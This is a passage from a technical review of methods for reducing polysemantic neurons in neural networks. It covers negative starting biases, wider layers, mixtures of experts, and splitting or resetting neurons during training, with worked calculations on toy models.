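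The selection is imperfect, because the matches for an aeroplane and a tree add up to 0.50, so the two together also activate the neuron. Such combinations are common, since eight features are present on average. If the matches with dogs and aeroplanes were 0.38 and 0.37, both features would cross the threshold at nearly the same time. A negative bias should therefore reduce broad mixing more reliably than it separates two features whose initial matches with a neuron are nearly equal. The experiments did not test nearly equal matches separately.

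A theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* supports the general account. If a sparse autoencoder is wide enough and its neurons all have the same fixed negative bias, within a suitable range, every feature ends up with at least one neuron that points almost exactly along that feature's direction. In the proof, this neuron's starting weights already matched that feature strongly and all other features weakly. The theorem assumes random feature directions and outputs so small that the neurons don't influence one another. Its bias also stays fixed, whereas Jermyn and colleagues let theirs decay.

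### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Negative starting biases did not make every neuron monosemantic. Each network trained this way still had 65 neurons with positive biases, and these responded to many features. There were about as many of these neurons as input dimensions, with 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128.

Together these neurons approximated a linear function that added a small amount to each output in proportion to the feature's strength. This improves the estimate for weak features, because the monosemantic neurons output zero for them even though the feature may be present. The function resembles an identity map restricted to 64 dimensions. Such a map returns on average $64/512$, or 0.125, of each feature, and the measured slopes were between 0.09 and 0.16.

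A linear function of 64 inputs needs at most 64 independent directions, which explains why the number of these neurons was so close to the input dimension. Jermyn and colleagues didn't know why there was one extra neuron. A possible reason is that the neurons need positive biases to keep the ReLU from cutting off negative values, and those biases add a constant to the output, which has no bias to cancel it. The constant can't be zero if 64 neurons carry 64 independent directions, but a 65th neuron makes it possible for the biases' contributions to cancel. Consistent with this, the measured contribution of the biases was close to zero.

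The sharing of these 65 neurons serves a purpose, so it isn't an accident of initialisation. These neurons also show that a neuron can respond to many features and still be easy to understand as part of a group.

### Comparison with an L1 penalty

Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks with an L1 penalty on activations and ordinary starting biases. The network that started with negative biases was about as monosemantic as the best of these, and its loss was at least as low. The penalty changes the loss function so that training favours solutions with fewer active neurons, whereas negative starting biases leave the loss function unchanged and only influence which of its minima training reaches.

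Each method needs tuning. A penalty that is too strong harms performance, while one that is too weak leaves more polysemantic neurons. More neurons also become polysemantic if the biases decay too fast, but training takes much longer if they decay too slowly. Jermyn and colleagues pointed out that the methods can be combined.

An L1 penalty reduces sharing here, whereas Lecomte and colleagues presented it as a cause of sharing. Both findings can hold because the comparisons differ. Their network was left with chance collisions between pairs of features. In the feature-recovery task, the comparison is with neurons that respond to most features, and a penalty can remove this broad mixing even if some pairs still share a neuron.

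### When the biases return too soon

The method was less reliable on a harder task. The network, now with 2,048 neurons, received the compressed difference between two lists of features and had to output the absolute value of each difference. Even with starting biases of −1, several runs ended up largely polysemantic. On this task, the more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss, so the polysemantic runs performed worse as well as being harder to interpret.

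A high learning rate or a slower decay fixed the problem. Jermyn and colleagues suggested that the harder task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases pass through the useful range before the neurons have specialised. This is consistent with how the decay works. While a neuron is silent, its bias shrinks by a constant proportion per step, so halving the decay rate doubles the time it takes to go from −0.4 to −0.1.

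Rare features caused the same difficulty in the original task. They appear less often in training, so the network learns them more slowly, and slower decay again produced more monosemantic neurons. Monosemanticity also declined when features were too common. The decline began when about 16 features were present at once, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. At that point the input no longer contains enough information to recover the features exactly.

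Jermyn and colleagues called the method somewhat fragile for these reasons. They proposed adjusting the decay for each neuron or linking it to how fast the other weights change. They also suggested a penalty that pulls biases towards a negative value throughout training. In preliminary tests, this penalty produced more monosemantic neurons than ordinary starting biases did, but the researchers had not established how strong it should be.

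### Selective neurons without assigned features

Subtracting 1 from every bias makes all neurons more selective but does not determine which feature each one learns. It therefore helps separate features into different neurons, but does not make their placement consistent across runs or let researchers plan it.

Neurons also do not learn features independently of one another. In the run where 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, only four of the 512 features had none. If each of the 513 monosemantic neurons had learned a feature at random, about 188 features would have had none. Something must have discouraged duplication, probably the process described in Kunin and colleagues' framework, in which a feature disappears from the remaining error once a neuron has fitted it. That run used ordinary starting biases, so the even spread did not depend on making them negative.

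Biases can influence assignment slightly more if they differ between neurons. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* divides an autoencoder's neurons into ten groups, with target activation rates from 10% down to 0.1%. All biases start at zero. Training then lowers the bias of any neuron that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. Theory and artificial data suggest that a feature present in a fraction $f$ of the data is mostly learned by neurons with a target between $f$ and roughly $\sqrt f$. A designer can therefore reserve some neurons for common features and others for rare ones, but can't decide which rare feature a particular neuron will learn.

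### No known replication in a larger model

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2022 experiments or a use of the method on a language model's own neurons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, cites the experiments for their separate finding that wider layers are more monosemantic. Later work has mostly used negative biases for other purposes or in other kinds of network.

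The method with ten groups is the most similar to starting neurons with negative biases. Its developers used it to train autoencoders with about 66,000 neurons on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the same level of sparsity, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Their features were also more consistent across seeds than those of TopK autoencoders, but less consistent than those of the L1 autoencoders in three of four comparisons. These results show that controlling biases during training is practical at this scale. However, the experiments didn't test negative starting values or change the language model's own neurons.

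Another line of work uses negative biases to save computation. *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023) started multi-layer networks with biases of 0, −0.5 or −1. The share of active neurons stayed fairly stable during training, and accuracy fell only marginally with the more negative values. A starting bias can therefore have a lasting effect on how often neurons fire, but the experiment did not measure how many features each neuron responded to.

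In deep networks, negative biases may cause a further problem that doesn't appear with a single hidden layer. In *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (2024), Price, Ball and colleagues studied a ReLU shifted to output zero below a positive threshold, which is equivalent to giving every neuron a fixed negative bias. They proved that this shift makes training unstable and that capping large activations overcomes the instability. With the cap, networks kept nearly full accuracy when up to 85% of activations were zero.

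Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that neurons which respond to the same inputs across models trained from different seeds tend to have large negative biases and fire rarely. But training produced those biases, so this doesn't show that starting with negative biases would create such neurons.

Jermyn and Schiefer later helped write *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which the team gave up on making language models fully monosemantic by design. They reported that neurons remained polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They attributed this to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the correct next word.

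Their example has four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that word perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If it fires for two, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Under the squared error that Jermyn and colleagues used in 2022, both options give a loss of 0.5. Changing the starting biases can determine which of two solutions with equal loss the model learns, but it is less likely to preserve a solution with a higher loss.

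However, the example has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own neuron, and the loss would be zero under either measure. The argument therefore counts against negative starting biases mainly if language models have more features than neurons, which Bricken and colleagues considered likely.

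## Adding neurons to make sharing less likely

If a language model has more features than neurons, no choice of starting biases can give each feature its own neuron. Wider layers could remove that shortage. Chance collisions are harder to remove, because they still happen when a layer has far more neurons than features.

### How wide the layer would have to be

In the L1 model, a layer of $m$ neurons with $n$ features ends up with about $n^2/4m$ shared neurons. With 256 features, a layer of 4,096 neurons still has about 4 shared neurons, and the number falls below one only above 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. With 10,000 features, that threshold rises to 25 million neurons, or 2,500 per feature. *Incidental polysemanticity* therefore considers adding neurons a much less realistic way to prevent chance collisions than to prevent superposition, which a layer can avoid once it has as many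 neurons as features.

A layer wide enough to average only one shared neuron still has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, if collisions are roughly independent. For a 95% chance of having none, the layer must be 20 times as wide.

Making sharing rare takes far fewer neurons than preventing it entirely. The fraction of features that share a neuron is about $n/2m$, which depends only on the number of neurons per feature. With ten neurons per feature, about 5% of features share, whether there are 256 features or 10,000. The benefit of each added neuron falls quickly as the layer widens. For 256 features, widening the layer from 256 to 512 neurons removes 32 shared neurons, or one for every eight neurons added. Widening it from 4,096 to 8,192 removes two, or one for every 2,048 added.

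Each feature in this model settles on one neuron, so 256 features leave about 3,844 of 4,096 neurons unused. The unused neurons have zero weights, so deleting them after training would not change the output. But the extra neurons increase the compute needed for training. A layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 25 million neurons would have about 205 billion weights to train.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which covered 256 features and at most 4,096 neurons. They assume an L1 penalty, features that never occur together, and random initial weights drawn the same way for every neuron. They also assume that the number of features stays fixed as the layer grows, but a wider network may learn additional, rarer features. If the number of features grows in proportion to the width, the fraction of features that share a neuron stays the same and the number of shared neurons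 rises.

### Width in the feature-recovery task

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layer in their task with 512 features, using both ordinary and negative starting biases.

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. The loss also fell with width until there were more neurons than features. After that it hardly improved, and extra neurons mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones.

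The fraction of monosemantic neurons, however, peaked at about one neuron per feature. A falling fraction doesn't necessarily mean more sharing. If each of the 512 features has one monosemantic neuron, these make up half of a layer of 1,024 neurons but a quarter of a layer of 2,048. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that limited training time also lowered the fraction, because the widest networks were still gaining monosemantic neurons after the loss had levelled off. These late gains were most noticeable when some features were much rarer than others, probably because the networks were still learning the rare ones.

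Negative starting biases increased the number of monosemantic neurons at most widths. They made many neurons monosemantic even in layers with fewer neurons than features, which ordinary biases did not do. They made no visible difference to the loss from 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly at 256, 384 and 512, and lowered it above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemantic neurons are a way of coping with too few neurons, and that one neuron per feature is the more natural solution once there are enough.

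These results support widening a layer up to the number of features. They don't test the $n^2/4m$ formula, because the experiments counted neurons that responded to a single feature, not pairs of features that shared a neuron.

Some features had two monosemantic neurons, and the second made the network's estimates more accurate. With one ReLU neuron, the output for a feature can bend only once. It stays near zero when the feature is weak and then rises in a straight line. A second neuron adds another bend, which came at a feature strength of about 0.8 in networks trained with $\epsilon=1/64$. Above that point, the output followed the true strength closely. With rarer features, the second bend came at about 0.6.

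### Paying for width with sparse connections

Each extra neuron in this task adds 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the width doubles the computation in the layer. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by leaving out connections at random. They used an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which each possible connection exists independently with the same probability, and kept the pattern fixed during training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably. With the same amount of computation, narrower dense layers performed better than wider sparse ones.

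The paper doesn't explain this failure, but the task suggests a reason. The random compression spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, so a neuron has to combine many inputs to distinguish one feature from the rest. If a neuron receives $k$ inputs, the typical interference from another feature is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the signal. This ratio is 0.125 with all 64 inputs and 0.25 with 16, so removing three quarters of the connections doubles the interference. A neuron may also lack the outgoing connection to the feature it detects best.

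Random connections should do less damage when each feature depends on only a few inputs. Training can also help choose the connections, as it does in weight-sparse transformers.

### Covering every feature

A layer without shared neurons can still fail to learn some features. In the modular-addition network of He and colleagues, each neuron ends up with one frequency, but some frequencies may not be learned by any neuron.

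Suppose each of $m$ neurons picks one of $n$ equally likely features, independently of the other neurons. A given feature is missed by all of them with probability $(1-1/n)^m$, so the expected number of missing features is

$$n\left(1-\frac1n\right)^m\approx n\,e^{-m/n}.$$

With 11 features, 11 neurons leave about 3.9 features uncovered on average. With 32 neurons, almost three per feature, the average is about 0.52, and there is still a 44% chance that at least one feature is uncovered. With 512 neurons, practically no features are uncovered.

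Covering all features this way takes far fewer neurons than avoiding all collisions in the L1 model, at least when there are many features. The table compares the widths at which the expected number of failures is about one.

| Features | One missing feature, if neurons choose features | One shared neuron, in the L1 model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25 | 30 |
| 256 | 1,420 | 16,384 |
| 10,000 | 92,000 | 25 million |

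The coverage calculation assumes that each neuron learns a feature independently of the others, which is a good approximation early in training when the starting weights are very small. It underestimates coverage if neurons become less likely to learn features that others have already learned, and overestimates it if some features are rare or weak, because neurons are less likely to learn those.

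Adding enough neurons to cover every feature means that some neurons duplicate others, though in modular addition the duplicates are useful. Among arrangements with the same number of neurons, He and colleagues found that the correct answer stood out most clearly when the network covered all frequencies and spread the phases evenly.

Having plenty of neurons doesn't guarantee that every one specialises. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* reports experiments with 4,096 neurons and 25 clusters of data, or about 164 neurons per cluster. Each cluster had its own direction that mattered for the prediction. In the ReLU networks, about 3,880 neurons were active, but only 16% of these had weights that pointed mainly along a single cluster's directions. About two thirds of that 16%, or roughly 10% of the active neurons, also received more than half of their total squared activation from that cluster.

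The activation function made a large difference at the same width. ReGLU, a gated activation that multiplies a ReLU output by a second weighted sum, left only about 406 neurons active. Of these, 44% specialised, and 96% of the specialised neurons responded mainly to their own cluster. The experiment did not vary the width, so it does not show whether narrower ReLU layers would have been less specialised.

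### More neurons with the same number of weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added neurons without adding nonzero weights. They first trained an ordinary dense network, usually for 25 passes through the data. They then replaced each neuron with two or more sub-neurons and divided its inputs among them without overlap. Each sub-neuron kept all of the original neuron's outgoing weights, so the researchers removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights from increasing. Finally, they trained the expanded and dense networks for equally long.

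The main test used logical formulas made up of clauses. A clause is true when all four of its variables are true, and the formula is true when at least one clause is. Each clause has its own variables and counts as one feature. In an example with eight clauses and eight neurons, the dense network reached 78.7% accuracy. Doubling the number of neurons raised accuracy to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random, and to 99.4% when each clause's variables stayed together.

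Kong and colleagues interpret the improvement as relief from superposition. But a single neuron can use four positive weights and a negative bias to detect a clause, so eight neurons were in principle enough for eight clauses. The dense network therefore struggled at least partly because training had not produced this arrangement, which is closer to incidental polysemanticity than to a shortage of neurons.

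Dividing each neuron's inputs at random reduces collisions but can leave some features uncovered. Kong and colleagues counted a collision whenever one neuron received all the variables of two clauses. If each clause has $k$ variables and each neuron is split into $\alpha$ sub-neurons with randomly chosen inputs, the expected number of collisions falls to about $1/\alpha^{2k-1}$ of its previous value. With four variables and two sub-neurons, this is $1/128$. But when 32 inputs are split in half at random, all four variables of a given clause land in the same half only about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, about 3.4 of the eight clauses would on average have no sub-neuron that receives all their variables. This probably explains part of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

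In further tests with eight clauses, the total capacity of the features, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with clause-based division and 6.8 with random division. A total of eight would mean that every clause had its own dimension. The average similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17, respectively. Similarity is the less informative measure, because two sub-neurons that share no inputs have a similarity of zero whatever they learn.

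Neither measure counts how many features each neuron responds to. Kong and colleagues also examined the connections directly and found fewer collisions with clause-based division, but dividing by clause uses knowledge about the features, which designers rarely have.

On images, the gains were largest in very narrow networks. For small pictures of clothing, dividing the inputs at random raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.8% when the original layer had three neurons, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% when it had ten. On another image dataset, with width fixed, the gains were larger when the network had to distinguish more classes. Dividing inputs according to estimated features worked no better than dividing them at random. These tests measured accuracy and the similarity of weights, so they don't show whether individual image features moved to separate neurons.

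The improvement came from both adding neurons and giving them separate inputs. Networks with the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights, but overlapping inputs, generally performed worse.

### Mixtures of experts

Another way to add neurons with little extra computation is to use only some of them for each input. A mixture-of-experts layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a layer is equivalent to one wide layer in which the neurons of all unselected experts output zero.

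The first experiments on width used ordinary eight-layer language models trained on written records of chess games. Each property of the board got the score of the sixth-layer neuron that best indicated it, and these scores were averaged. Widening only the hidden layers improved the average more than widening the whole model. With 8,192 hidden neurons, the average was 0.53 out of 1. A model with 2,048 hidden neurons plus a sparse autoencoder had a similar total number of parameters and scored 0.45.

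This measure favours wide layers because they offer more candidate neurons for each property. It also allows one neuron to be the best indicator of two unrelated properties. The result is therefore good evidence that wider layers have individual neurons that indicate more properties, but it doesn't show that each of those neurons responds to only one property.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) kept the total size fixed in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Their toy models had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, either in one dense layer or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, the number of features per dimension fell towards one. The dense model, which used more superposition, had a lower loss than the mixture models at every feature frequency, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

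The paper describes these models as more monosemantic, but uses the term to refer to less overlap between directions. The experts' hidden layers have no activation function, so features don't have to line up with neurons.

The same study provides unusually direct evidence that starting weights can determine where a feature is represented, though it shows this for experts, not neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights so that each expert initially received certain features. When each of four experts started with one important feature, it ended up representing only that feature. When each started with five, it used a dimension mainly for the most important one.

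A larger test compared 100 models with ordinary random router weights and 100 with assigned groups of features, all with ten experts each. Based on the reported counts, experts represented about seven features without superposition in each ordinary model and about ten in each model with assigned groups. The method requires knowing the features in advance, which was easy here because each feature was a single input.

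In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, in 12 full-sized language models. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers that read between one and 64 neurons. Classifiers that read only one neuron were often almost perfect in mixture-of-experts models but performed poorly in dense ones. Classifiers did better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, than on the dense OLMo-7B. They also tended to score higher on models that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time.

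The comparison puts dense models at a disadvantage. Herbst and colleagues chose the best layer for each concept, and in mixture-of-experts models they also chose the best expert, which gave those models more chances to succeed. They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. The classifiers tested whether one neuron could detect a concept, not whether it also responded to other concepts. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that the experts are fully monosemantic.

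### Less sharing or more copies

When a layer has fewer neurons than features, some features have to share a neuron, and adding neurons reduces this sharing. Once the layer has more neurons than features, the L1 model still predicts that adding neurons reduces collisions, but most of the added neurons do nothing. In modular addition, where each neuron already has one feature, the added neurons learn the same features as other neurons.

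Widening a sparse autoencoder can also add monosemantic units without raising their share. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared autoencoders of different widths, up to 64 times the size of the original layer. Wider ones had more units above any given monosemanticity score, but the average score stayed about the same. The extra width would therefore help someone find a clean unit for a particular feature, but a unit picked at random would be about as clean on average as in a narrower autoencoder.

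Widening a layer can also make features share directions less, even if they still share neurons. In small ReLU networks trained on artificial languages, *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found that information about individual items and information about their classes shared directions less when the hidden layer was wider. Width had no such effect in networks without an activation function.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), however, found that the feature each neuron responded to most strongly stood out less in larger language models. It compared 1,000 randomly chosen neurons at each of six model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is evidence against the idea that larger models automatically have more selective neurons, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width, because larger models also have more layers. They may also learn many more features, so they may not have more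 neurons per feature.

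## Splitting, resetting and re-initialising neurons during training

A wide layer in the L1 model ends up with a few shared neurons and many unused ones. One way to use the unused neurons is to give them new random weights during training, in the hope that they take over features from the shared neurons. Another is to split a shared neuron into two copies and let training separate its features. Researchers have studied resets much more than splits, but mainly to keep networks able to learn, not to make them easier to interpret.

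### Why a new neuron may stay idle

A re-initialised neuron learns from the error that the rest of the network still makes. Suppose it starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't change the output at first. The gradient of each outgoing weight is the neuron's activation multiplied by the remaining error at that output. If dogs and aeroplanes share another neuron with opposite signs, both outputs are already correct, so the error is zero and the new neuron's outgoing weights stay at zero.

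In the L1 model, the penalty also removes new weights. Once the dog feature has settled on one neuron with weight $w$, feature benefit and the penalty balance, so $(1-w^2)\,w=\lambda$. The growth threshold, $\lambda/(1-w^2)$, then equals $w$, so a new weight for dogs can grow only if it is larger than the existing one. With $\lambda=0.12$, the existing weight is about 0.93. A typical starting weight in a layer of 256 neurons is about 0.06, and a new weight of that size shrinks to zero in about half a unit of time.

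New weights are more useful for a feature that has no neuron, which can happen when a feature loses a malign collision. Its encoding is zero, so the threshold for a new weight to grow is only $\lambda$. In this model, resetting unused neurons can therefore recover lost features, but it does not separate features that share a neuron.

### Splitting a shared neuron

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposed splitting as a possible remedy. Splitting means duplicating the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and continuing training. Lecomte and colleagues hoped that one copy would take over the first feature and the other the second.

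Before the noise, the split leaves the network's function unchanged, because

$$a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)=\tfrac a2\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)+\tfrac a2\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b).$$

This holds for any activation function $\sigma$. The noise is necessary because identical copies would never diverge.

The L1 model uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, so halving only the outgoing weights is impossible there. The equivalent is to divide every weight of the shared neuron by $\sqrt2$. If dogs had a weight of 1 and aeroplanes a weight of −1, their encodings on the two copies become

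$$(0.71,\;0.71)\quad\text{and}\quad(-0.71,\;-0.71).$$

The encodings still have length 1 and an inner product of −1, so the outputs are unchanged. But the sum of absolute weights in each encoding has risen from 1 to 1.41, which raises the penalty. Moving all of a feature's weight back to one copy lowers the penalty again.

What happens next is a deduction from the model's equations, not an experimental result. Each feature starts a new race between the two copies, and the copy with the slightly larger weight for that feature wins. The two races don't affect each other, because the overlap between the encodings stays negative and the ReLU removes it. If the noise is independent for each weight, each feature is equally likely to end up on either copy, so dogs and aeroplanes separate with probability 1/2. If they don't separate, they end up together again on one copy and the other is empty.

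The loss does not improve these odds, because it is the same for both outcomes. But repeating the procedure on the pairs that stayed together leaves an expected fraction $2^{-r}$ of the original pairs sharing a neuron after $r$ rounds. In a layer of 256 neurons and 256 features, the expected 64 shared neurons would fall to 32 after one round and to one after six. Splitting each shared neuron into eight copies at once would work as well as three rounds with two copies, because two features end up in the same copy with probability 1/8.

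None of this requires a wider layer. If $s$ neurons each hold two features, the $n$ features occupy only $n-s$ neurons. A layer with at least $n$ neurons therefore has at least $s$ unused ones, which can hold the copies.

The few extra training steps suggested in the proposal would not be enough in this model. While the two weights for a feature are nearly equal, the gap between them grows at a rate of only about $1.41\lambda$. If they start 0.01 apart and $\lambda$ is small, the smaller one takes about $3.4/\lambda$ to reach zero, several times as long as the original race, which lasted about $1/\lambda$. Larger noise reduces this time, to about $1.7/\lambda$ for a starting gap of 0.1, but disturbs the network's outputs more.

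Coordinated changes would separate the two features more reliably than independent noise. If we add 0.01 to every incoming weight of one copy and subtract 0.01 from every incoming weight of the other, the dog weights become 0.72 and 0.70, and the aeroplane weights become −0.70 and −0.72. The dog weight is now larger in magnitude on the first copy and the aeroplane weight on the second, so the features separate every time. This works because a benign collision always involves opposite signs. It would not help two features that share a neuron for some other reason, such as never occurring in the same context.

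Noise that only makes one copy of a neuron slightly stronger than the other for all features alike would never separate dogs from aeroplanes, because both would move to the stronger copy.

The prediction also depends on the penalty. Without it, or some other process that concentrates features, the loss is no lower with one copy than with two. Training would correct the small error that the noise introduced and could then stop, leaving two nearly identical shared neurons.

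No one seems to have published a test of the proposal, even in the L1 model. In the closest experiment, Kong and colleagues expanded partly trained networks, but they gave the sub-neurons separate inputs instead of making noisy copies.

### Splitting where it lowers the loss

An older line of work splits neurons to make a small network more accurate. Liu, Wu and Wang derived a rule for which neurons to split and in which direction to move the copies in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (2019). Their algorithm trains the network normally until the loss stops falling, splits the neurons whose splitting should reduce the loss most, and then resumes training.

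To see where the rule comes from, suppose a neuron with parameters $\theta$ has the output $\sigma(\theta,x)$. The algorithm replaces it with two copies that each contribute half of the output, with parameters $\theta+\epsilon v$ and $\theta-\epsilon v$. To first order the two changes cancel. What remains is a change in the output of

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,v^{T}\,\nabla^2_{\theta}\sigma(\theta,x)\,v ,$$

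which depends on how the neuron's output curves as its parameters change. Multiplying by $\Phi'$, the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output, and averaging over the data gives a change in loss of $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}v^{T}Sv$, with

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\Phi'(\sigma(\theta,x))\,\nabla^2_{\theta}\sigma(\theta,x)\big].$$

Liu and colleagues call $S$ the splitting matrix. If its smallest eigenvalue is negative, splitting the neuron along the corresponding eigenvector lowers the loss. They proved that, in this case, two equally weighted copies are the best choice among all splits into any number of nearby copies. The algorithm splits the neurons for which this eigenvalue is most negative.

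The rule does not select neurons in benign collisions, where two features share a neuron without causing errors. $S$ contains $\Phi'$, which is zero on every example if the shared neuron already gives the right outputs. All the eigenvalues of $S$ are then zero, and the algorithm requires a clearly negative one. It could select a shared neuron that still causes errors, for example because its two features often occur together, but it would do so to lower the loss, not to reduce the number of features per neuron.

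Splitting can also stop too early to serve its original purpose. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) points out that the loss can get stuck at a fairly high value once no neuron has a useful split. It addresses this with signed splitting, which also allows the copies to make negative contributions.

### Resetting neurons that do little

Reset methods look for neurons that the network can spare. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that learn by trial and error, mainly from playing Atari games. They scored each neuron by its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer:

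$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1m\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}.$$

ReDo checks all neurons at regular intervals and counts a neuron as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.1 in the experiments. It draws new incoming weights for dormant neurons from the distribution used at initialisation and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If the threshold is zero, this doesn't change the network's output.

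The number of dormant neurons rose steadily during ordinary training on the games, and neurons that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. ReDo greatly reduced their number. On 17 games, it also prevented the collapse in performance that otherwise occurred with more training updates per step of play. Sokar and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the changing targets in reinforcement learning. When they trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but it rose when they kept reshuffling the labels. A network trained once on fixed data may therefore have few dormant neurons for ReDo to recycle.

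Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a single network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to distinguish two classes of images. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network. To prevent this loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, they developed continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the least useful neurons throughout training. A neuron's utility $u_i$ is a running average of its activation multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights:

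$$u_i\leftarrow\eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}| ,$$

where $\eta$ determines how slowly the average changes. The method protects newly reset neurons for a number of updates so that they have time to become useful. It appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely. The later journal version, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, reports that many neurons in the networks that had lost plasticity were dormant or had become similar to one another.

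Bricken and colleagues applied a related idea to the sparse autoencoders of *Towards Monosemanticity*. At several points in training, they looked for units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each dead unit towards an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, choosing inputs with probability proportional to the square of their loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* later used an extra loss term instead, which trains dead units to reconstruct the error left by the active units. Combined with encoder and decoder directions that started out parallel, this left only 7% of the 16 million units in one autoencoder dead. Both methods direct dead units towards the remaining error, so they would not assign another unit to two features that one unit already reconstructs well.

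ReDo and continual backpropagation give their highest scores to the neurons whose features need separating. In an L1 model with 256 neurons, 256 equally common features and nonzero weights that all have a size of 1, a neuron with two features is active twice as often as a neuron with one. Its outgoing weights also have twice the total size, so its utility is four times as high.

| Neuron | ReDo score | Utility, relative to a neuron with one feature |
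|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | 0 |
| One feature | 1 | 1 |
| Two features with opposite signs | 2 | 4 |

Both methods would reset the unused neurons first and the shared ones last. Outside this simple case, reversing the ranking wouldn't reliably identify shared neurons, because a neuron with one common feature can be more active than a neuron with two rare ones.

Sokar and colleagues measured game scores and dormancy, and Dohare and colleagues mainly measured accuracy across tasks. Their results show that resets can keep neurons in use, but not whether features ended up on separate neurons.

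### Resetting single weights

*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that resets the least useful individual weights instead of whole neurons. Its most successful version estimates a weight's utility as $|w\,g_w|$, where $g_w$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The method then redraws low-utility weights from the initial distribution. Setting them to the mean of that distribution, usually zero, did not prevent the loss of plasticity.

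They compared this with ReDo and continual backpropagation on a sequence of 1,000 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits differently. The networks had three hidden layers of either 100 or 10 neurons. Some also used layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread.

Resetting weights kept performance stable in all four combinations of network size and layer normalisation. Resetting neurons worked equally well in the larger network without layer normalisation but less well in the other three. In a layer of ten neurons, resetting one replaces a tenth of the layer, so a mistake does more harm. The result with layer normalisation matters more for current models because transformers routinely use it.

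The advantage was smaller in a vision transformer that learned five more image classes at a time, up to 100. None of the methods helped until Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues changed how the network parameterised its layer normalisation. Resetting weights then reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it. Training became unstable on the last task with ReDo and continual backpropagation.

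Later work has adapted these methods to other settings. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) resets weights in pretrained networks before fine-tuning them on a new task. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) applies continual backpropagation to networks with tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. It redefines utility to favour neurons whose outputs are not close to these limits, so which neurons count as useful depends on the activation function.

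In principle, resetting individual weights works better for shared neurons than resetting whole neurons, because it can remove one feature and leave the other. In the L1 model, one could set the aeroplane weight on the shared neuron to zero and give the aeroplane feature new weights on unused neurons. Its encoding would then be short, so the growth threshold would be low, and the missing feature would leave a large error to learn from. The aeroplane feature would settle on a new neuron, and the dog feature would stay on the original one. But the published methods select weights with low utility, not one of two important weights on the same neuron. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured accuracy, not polysemanticity.

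### The risk of erasing what the network has learned

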